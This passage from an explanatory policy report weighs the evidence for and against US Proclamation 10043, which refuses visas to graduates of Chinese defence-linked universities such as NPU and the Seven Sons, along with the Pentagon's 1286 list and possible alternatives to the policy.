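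The committee also said it had found "thousands" of students from other Chinese universities with defence ties. Many of these universities are among the 58, including Peking University and Tsinghua, that China's defence science agency, SASTIND, helps to run. The State Department has never said that the proclamation covers all 58, so the presence of their students is weak evidence that officers failed to apply it. The committee wants to refuse visas to applicants affiliated with any of the 58 and to anyone with a China Scholarship Council award, which would be a far larger ban than the one it accuses Biden of neglecting.

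The investigation affected universities more than visas. The University of Illinois told the committee in July 2025 that it would close its joint engineering institute with Zhejiang University and end its joint degree programs with Chinese universities. None of the joint programs that the committee named involved a Seven Sons university.

### The Pentagon's list and the reports of wider refusals

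In July 2026 the Pentagon added some of China's best-known civilian universities to its 1286 list, which names foreign institutions that it considers a risk to US-funded research. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reported that the additions included Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The research firm Kharon identified Shandong University as another. The list now has 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. The Pentagon gave no evidence against individual institutions when it announced the update.

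The list takes its name from section 1286 of a 2019 defence act and governs research money, not visas. Since fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves a listed institution, according to Kharon. Researchers with Pentagon funding also may not use a listed institution's equipment. Kharon reports that the Seven Sons were among the institutions added early, so the July additions made little difference to NPU.

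Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that the government tends to begin with "easily defensible targets" and broaden its restrictions later. The 1286 list fits this pattern, as it began with defence universities and military academies and added civilian universities in 2025.

On 14 October 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked the Pentagon to add 58 universities, 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 62 laboratories to its list of institutions linked to the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026). He also asked it to add the China Scholarship Council and to bar researchers funded by the council from Pentagon projects.

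The 58 universities appear to be the SASTIND group from the committee's 2025 report. But that group includes Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong, which the Pentagon had added to its list in July, so either Moolenaar's 58 are a slightly different set or some were already listed. Even if the Pentagon accepts every name, the universities' graduates will not automatically lose access to US visas.

Since November 2026, applicants have reported online that consular officers refused them under Proclamation 10043 because they had attended universities on the 1286 list other than the eight that accounted for most earlier refusals. No known official statement, published refusal sheet or report from an established news outlet confirms these accounts. The State Department's annual tables will not confirm or refute them, because the tables do not show where applicants studied.

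The reports are plausible, because the Secretary of State can change the secret list of covered entities without telling anyone, and the Pentagon has published a list of names the Secretary could use. But applicants can also be wrong about the cause of their visa trouble. Spreitzer thought some students had blamed the proclamation for refusals with a different cause, and long delays are now common even for people it should not affect.

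Phoenix TV interviewed a mechanical engineer it called Chen Chuan, who had recently earned a doctorate at a university in North Carolina. Chen had gone home to marry and applied in Wuhan in August 2025 for a J-1 visa to return as a postdoctoral researcher. Chen's Chinese universities were not among the proclamation's main targets, yet the case was still in administrative processing almost a year later. Chen said an outright refusal might have been easier to accept.

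If the reports are true, the number of universities whose graduates risk refusal could grow from about eight to several dozen. The rules would not change for NPU graduates, but they might gain allies in opposing them, since Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong have many more prominent alumni and American partners than the Seven Sons do.

### What Beijing has done beyond protesting

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the July 2026 update by accusing the United States of "politicizing, weaponizing and instrumentalizing scientific cooperation", Kharon reported. Wang Wenbin had complained about the proclamation in similar terms several years earlier.

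The Chinese government has been readier to retaliate over companies than over students. When the Pentagon expanded its separate list of Chinese military companies, a few weeks before the 1286 update, China imposed sanctions on American firms. China is not known to have banned American graduate students in response to Proclamation 10043, and in November 2023 Xi Jinping offered to bring 50,000 young Americans to China over five years. A matching ban would have achieved little, because far fewer Americans study in China than Chinese in the United States, and it would have undercut China's argument that academic exchange should stay open.

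Friendlier relations between the two presidents have not helped NPU graduates so far. Trump and Xi met in September and November 2026, but neither government is known to have announced a change to the proclamation after either meeting. The unconfirmed reports of wider refusals also began that November.

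## Does the policy protect American research?

Proclamation 10043 probably prevents some useful knowledge from reaching China's defence industry, but no known study has measured how much. There is good evidence that NPU and the rest of the Seven Sons supply that industry with engineers, but much less that their graduates learn militarily useful things in American laboratories and take them home, or that refusing visas prevents this. Most Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates have stayed in the United States, so some refusals may leave China with engineers it would otherwise have lost.

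### Where Seven Sons graduates work

China's state-owned defence companies hired about 6,000 graduates directly from 29 leading Chinese universities in 2019, according to CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*. Three-quarters of them, or about 4,500, came from the Seven Sons. The paper's employment data show 47,482 graduates from those seven universities that year, so roughly one in ten went straight to a state-owned defence company.

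The share of graduates who end up in defence work must be higher, because this count leaves out the armed forces, private contractors and people who join after further study. CSET's headline figures do not separate NPU from the other six universities. If NPU were typical, about 600 of its 6,334 graduates would have joined these companies in 2019.

The companies hired far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees, which fits the proclamation's focus on graduate study. But the count includes only people who came directly from a Chinese university, so it doesn't show how many engineers the companies hire who have returned from the United States.

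The universities' ties to the state go beyond recruitment. Murphy (2024), in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, describes how the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology funds them and helps choose their leaders. In 2016 China's defence science agency called them "military engineering universities". Murphy concluded that working with them carries a higher risk, but that the risk of any one collaboration depends on the project, the people and the field.

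A ban on these seven universities would also miss the other 22, which supplied about 1,500 of the recruits in 2019. CSET found that the vast majority of Chinese civilian universities have at least some connection to the defence industry.

### What they could learn in the United States

*Technology Transfers to the PRC Military and U.S. Countermeasures* (Ford 2020) is the State Department's fullest defence of the rule. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued that people can pass on technology in ordinary conversation, as "know how" or "know why", without shipping a device or copying a file. He called the proclamation a "middle way" between a technology embargo and letting China go on taking American research, and wrote that it targeted a few "bad apples".

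The House Select Committee on the CCP made a similar argument about fundamental research, which scientists intend to publish. In its view, much of the value of this research is in what never reaches a journal: raw data, laboratory access, repeated experiments and early knowledge of discoveries. This is plausible, because a paper on a new engine material seldom describes every version that cracked, and knowing which ones did could save a rival laboratory months.

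The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* counted more than 700 publications that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved partners linked to China's defence sector. These show joint research, but anyone can read published papers, and a Chinese co-author may never have needed an American visa. The committee also found that one university paid 402 Chinese graduate staff from federal grants or contracts, 205 of them in engineering. It called their work "sensitive research", but a student's source of pay is weak evidence of what the student works on. Maryland told the committee that its payroll records do not identify the laboratories where students work.

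The argument is strongest for doctoral students and visiting researchers, who may spend years in a laboratory. Zwetsloot and colleagues report that China experts and university officials consider researchers, on average, a greater risk than students. But the proclamation treats master's students the same way, and they probably make up about three-quarters of the students affected, many of whom mainly take classes.

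### Would the rule have stopped the known cases?

Ford described four cases to show the danger. The rule would have had a different effect in each:

- A student working with an American aerospace professor claimed to come from a civilian institution but was an expert on anti-satellite technology. The student's address in China was a college for PLA officers. The rule covers someone with that tie, but only if a consular officer discovers it.
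- A student at Boston University hid the fact that she was a PLA lieutenant with ties to the military's National University of Defense Technology. The same difficulty applies. Her China Scholarship Council award might have given her away, but officers do not seem to refuse everyone who has one.
- A cancer researcher on a J-1 visa tried to smuggle 21 vials of research material out of Boston. Ford mentioned no tie to a defence university, and without one the rule would not have applied.
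- A professor who did classified work for the Pentagon gave closely similar research to a Chinese government institute. Someone in that job would almost certainly not have been on a student or exchange visa.

The two cases that best fit the rule both involved people who lied about their backgrounds. An NPU graduate who fills in the form honestly is much easier to refuse than an officer with a cover story. Ford did not identify any of the four as a graduate of the Seven Sons. He called such cases "distressingly common" but gave no total.

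However, criminal cases are a poor measure of the whole problem. A graduate who learns from open research in California and then takes a job at a missile institute in Xi'an may have broken no American law. Defenders of the rule can reasonably say it exists to prevent this kind of transfer.

### How many stay in the United States

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) cites National Science Foundation data showing that 83 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American STEM doctorates in 2012 stayed in the United States. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) gives a rate of about 87 percent for science and engineering. At those rates, three or four of the 25 NPU alumni who earned American doctorates in 2017 would have left.

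Neither figure covers master's students or separates out the Seven Sons, and both predate Trump's second term. Students with government scholarships are probably more likely to leave, because the China Scholarship Council may require its scholars to work in China for at least two years afterwards, according to Law and Border.

The strongest objection to the rule rests on high stay rates. Suppose 100 NPU graduates want to do American doctorates. If the United States admits them all, about 17 will leave with American training. If it refuses them all, up to 100 will remain in China with Chinese training. Assuming both groups are equally likely to work in defence, the refusals would set China back only if an American doctorate made an engineer almost six times as useful to the defence industry as Chinese training would.

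That calculation is rough and probably overstates the objection. Some of the 100 would go to a third country. People who stay in the United States can also pass on what they know, and Ford stressed that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services and that the authorities can pressure them from home. But this danger applies to graduates of every Chinese university, so it is not a reason to single out NPU.

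The policy's harm to American research is easier to see than its benefit. Chinese students earned 17 percent of American science and engineering doctorates in 2020, and most have gone on to work in American science. For this reason, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have criticised the visa limits as too broad.

### What researchers have measured

The best data on students' choices end in 2019, the year before Trump signed the proclamation. Flynn and colleagues studied the effect of rising tension between the United States and China from 2016, using public CVs from 129,223 people who had started STEM doctorates around the world since 2008. They compared students with Chinese names to other students before and after 2016. This difference-in-differences method removes trends shared by both groups, such as a general loss of interest in American universities.

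The students with Chinese names became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American program, a fall of about 15 percent relative to the whole sample's average. The fall was larger, 5.7 points, among those from top-ranked universities. The researchers estimate that 5,760 Chinese STEM students who would otherwise have started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not. More of the students chose other English-speaking countries, but the share choosing China did not increase. If refused NPU graduates do the same, China gains fewer engineers than the objection implies, though other governments may also be reluctant to admit applicants whom the United States considers security risks.

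Flynn and colleagues also found that scientists with Chinese names who were already in the United States published 8 to 11 percent less than comparable colleagues. Output did not fall significantly among scientists in China who had relied on American research. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to perceived hostility, because it began before most of the formal restrictions and also affected people the restrictions did not target. Their results don't measure the effect of Proclamation 10043, but they suggest that a policy can drive away many more people than it formally excludes.

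There is better evidence that losing American partners hurts Chinese science. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) studied the China Initiative, a Justice Department program launched in 2018 to investigate scientists suspected of passing research to China. They compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans with others who had worked with Europeans. The program reduced the first group's yearly citations by 6 percent, and the effect was larger for highly productive researchers in fields that Americans dominated.

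The two studies are compatible. Flynn and colleagues studied people in China who cited American work, which they could still read, while Aghion and colleagues studied people who had lost American co-authors. Aghion and colleagues' result supports the Select Committee's view that personal contact matters. But a student visa differs from a joint project between established scientists, and citations do not measure military value.

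China also depends less on foreign partners than it used to. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that Chinese scientific output rose from about 604,000 publications in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. The paper calls this a 54 percent increase, but by its own counts output more than doubled. By 2025, 82 percent of publications had no foreign co-author, and their citation rate was no longer below the world average. Work with foreign partners still had more impact. Murphy's contacts in China warn that false data and citation trading inflate such statistics, so China's progress may be less impressive than it looks.

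### Why falling student numbers prove little

Stricter enforcement of the proclamation could explain only a small part of the 34 percent fall in F-1 visas for Chinese students between May and August 2025. The United States issued 21,041 fewer of these visas than in the same months of 2024, while the usual upper estimate is that the rule affects 5,000 people a year. F-1 visas also go to undergraduates, whom the rule exempts.

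The pause in visa interviews and Rubio's threat of revocations are more likely causes, and American universities were also short of money. APS News' *Enrollment in US physics graduate programs declined in fall 2025* (2026) reports that uncertain federal funding and visa problems reduced the number of new physics students. Miller and Smith found in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that major research universities accepted 15 percent fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025.

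The longer decline is also too large for the proclamation to explain. Murphy puts the number of Chinese students in the United States at more than 370,000 in 2019–20 and 290,000 in 2022–23, and the US-China Education Trust gives 277,000 for 2024. Even if the rule had kept out 5,000 people in each of the three intakes after it took effect, it would account for less than a fifth of the fall to 2022–23. COVID-19 closed consulates and campuses during the same period.

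### Is a university a fair test of risk?

Critics object that the rule judges applicants by where they studied, whatever they have done since. Supporters reply that an officer cannot discern intentions in a short interview, and that someone planning to pass on technology would be unlikely to admit it. A degree is easy to check, but it is a crude test if only about one in ten Seven Sons graduates goes directly into a state defence company. Zwetsloot and colleagues add that these are elite universities in China, and that nobody knows how much students consider military links when they enrol.

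The United States already screened for risk before 2020. Ford's bureau alone checked more than 100,000 visa applications a year for possible links to weapons technology. Many Chinese scientists also go through Visas Mantis, a multi-agency check on applicants who might gain access to sensitive technology. The immigration lawyer behind Law and Border has seen the check catch scientists who had hidden their ties to the PLA. Export controls still apply after a student arrives. CSIS's *Foreign Students and Technology Transfer* explains that describing or showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed" export.

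These checks leave a gap. Export rules mostly exempt fundamental research, and the older ground for refusing a visa applies only when officials have reason to believe the applicant will break export law. A State Department official told the Senate in 2018 that the department lacked adequate powers to refuse Chinese students it considered risky, according to Zwetsloot and colleagues. The proclamation filled that gap, but it covers everyone with a degree from certain universities, not just the applicants who worried officials.

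The case for secrecy is weaker. Officials fear that China would work around a published list of universities, but students had identified eight likely universities by mid-2021 by comparing refusals, and an NPU graduate cannot exchange her degree for another. Keeping the exempt fields secret makes more sense, because an applicant could describe a missile project as harmless if she knew which descriptions would pass. Even so, Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that vagueness can hide disagreements about the policy and make the policy harder to oversee.

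### The alternatives

Case-by-case screening would most directly address the complaint that the policy judges people by their university. Murphy recommends it for academic partnerships, and Law and Border recommends narrowing the entry ban to people who come for an illicit purpose. Officers would need to know what each applicant plans to work on, with whom and in which laboratory, and Maryland's records show that universities do not always know this themselves. Screening would also be slow, and a long delay is not much better than a refusal for a student due to start in September. Visas Mantis checks have sometimes taken more than a year, and one of the lawyer's clients waited eight years.

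Universities could do some of the screening themselves. In 2022 a China strategy group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) advised the university not to accept visitors or postdoctoral researchers affiliated with the Seven Sons, according to *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026). This would still screen people by institution, but it focuses on those who come to do research. Other universities told the Select Committee that they relied on the State Department's decision to issue a visa when judging security risks.

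A published list of universities, which Law and Border also recommends, would let applicants know whether the rule affected them before they paid for tests and turned down places elsewhere, without narrowing the rule. It might serve the policy's purpose better than secrecy, since some Chinese teenagers would avoid NPU if they knew that a degree from it would close off American graduate schools. The Pentagon already publishes its 1286 list, so naming Chinese universities is evidently possible.

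Limits by field would be based on what a student is going to learn, but they could easily become much broader than the present rule. Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work* estimates that restricting all 18 technologies the government calls critical could affect more than 100,000 students from mainland China and Hong Kong, over a third of the total. A 2020 Senate bill described by Thomas would have barred most Chinese nationals from graduate study in any STEM subject. A short list of military specialities, such as hypersonic flight, would affect far fewer people but would miss dual-use subjects like machine learning, which worry American officials at least as much.

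Some technology reaches the Seven Sons by routes that do not depend on student visas. CSET found that 13 American technology companies set up training programs with these universities in 2018 and 2019, mostly to train teachers and design courses in subjects such as machine learning and chip design. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reported that at least 23 Chinese companies listed as Nvidia partners had won contracts since 2022 to supply bodies on the Entity List, including five of the Seven Sons. Procurement records do not show that every contract included Nvidia products, but some tenders specified its chips by name.

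Controls on sales and joint projects can stop a specific transfer without excluding a person. For example, the Pentagon bans funding for fundamental research with institutions on the 1286 list. Export controls are harder to enforce when a Chinese reseller makes the sale, and they may encourage China to develop its own technology. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that Chinese companies spent more on research and applied for more patents after the United States listed them, but other research has found that listing reduced the number and quality of patents.

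Any restriction the United States imposes alone also leaves laboratories in other countries open. CSET's *The U.S. Needs Multilateral Initiatives to Counter Chinese Tech Transfer* argues for working with allies, and the shift towards other English-speaking countries after 2016 supports that advice. An NPU graduate who studies jet engines in Britain or Australia instead of California may learn much the same things, and the United States loses the chance to keep her.
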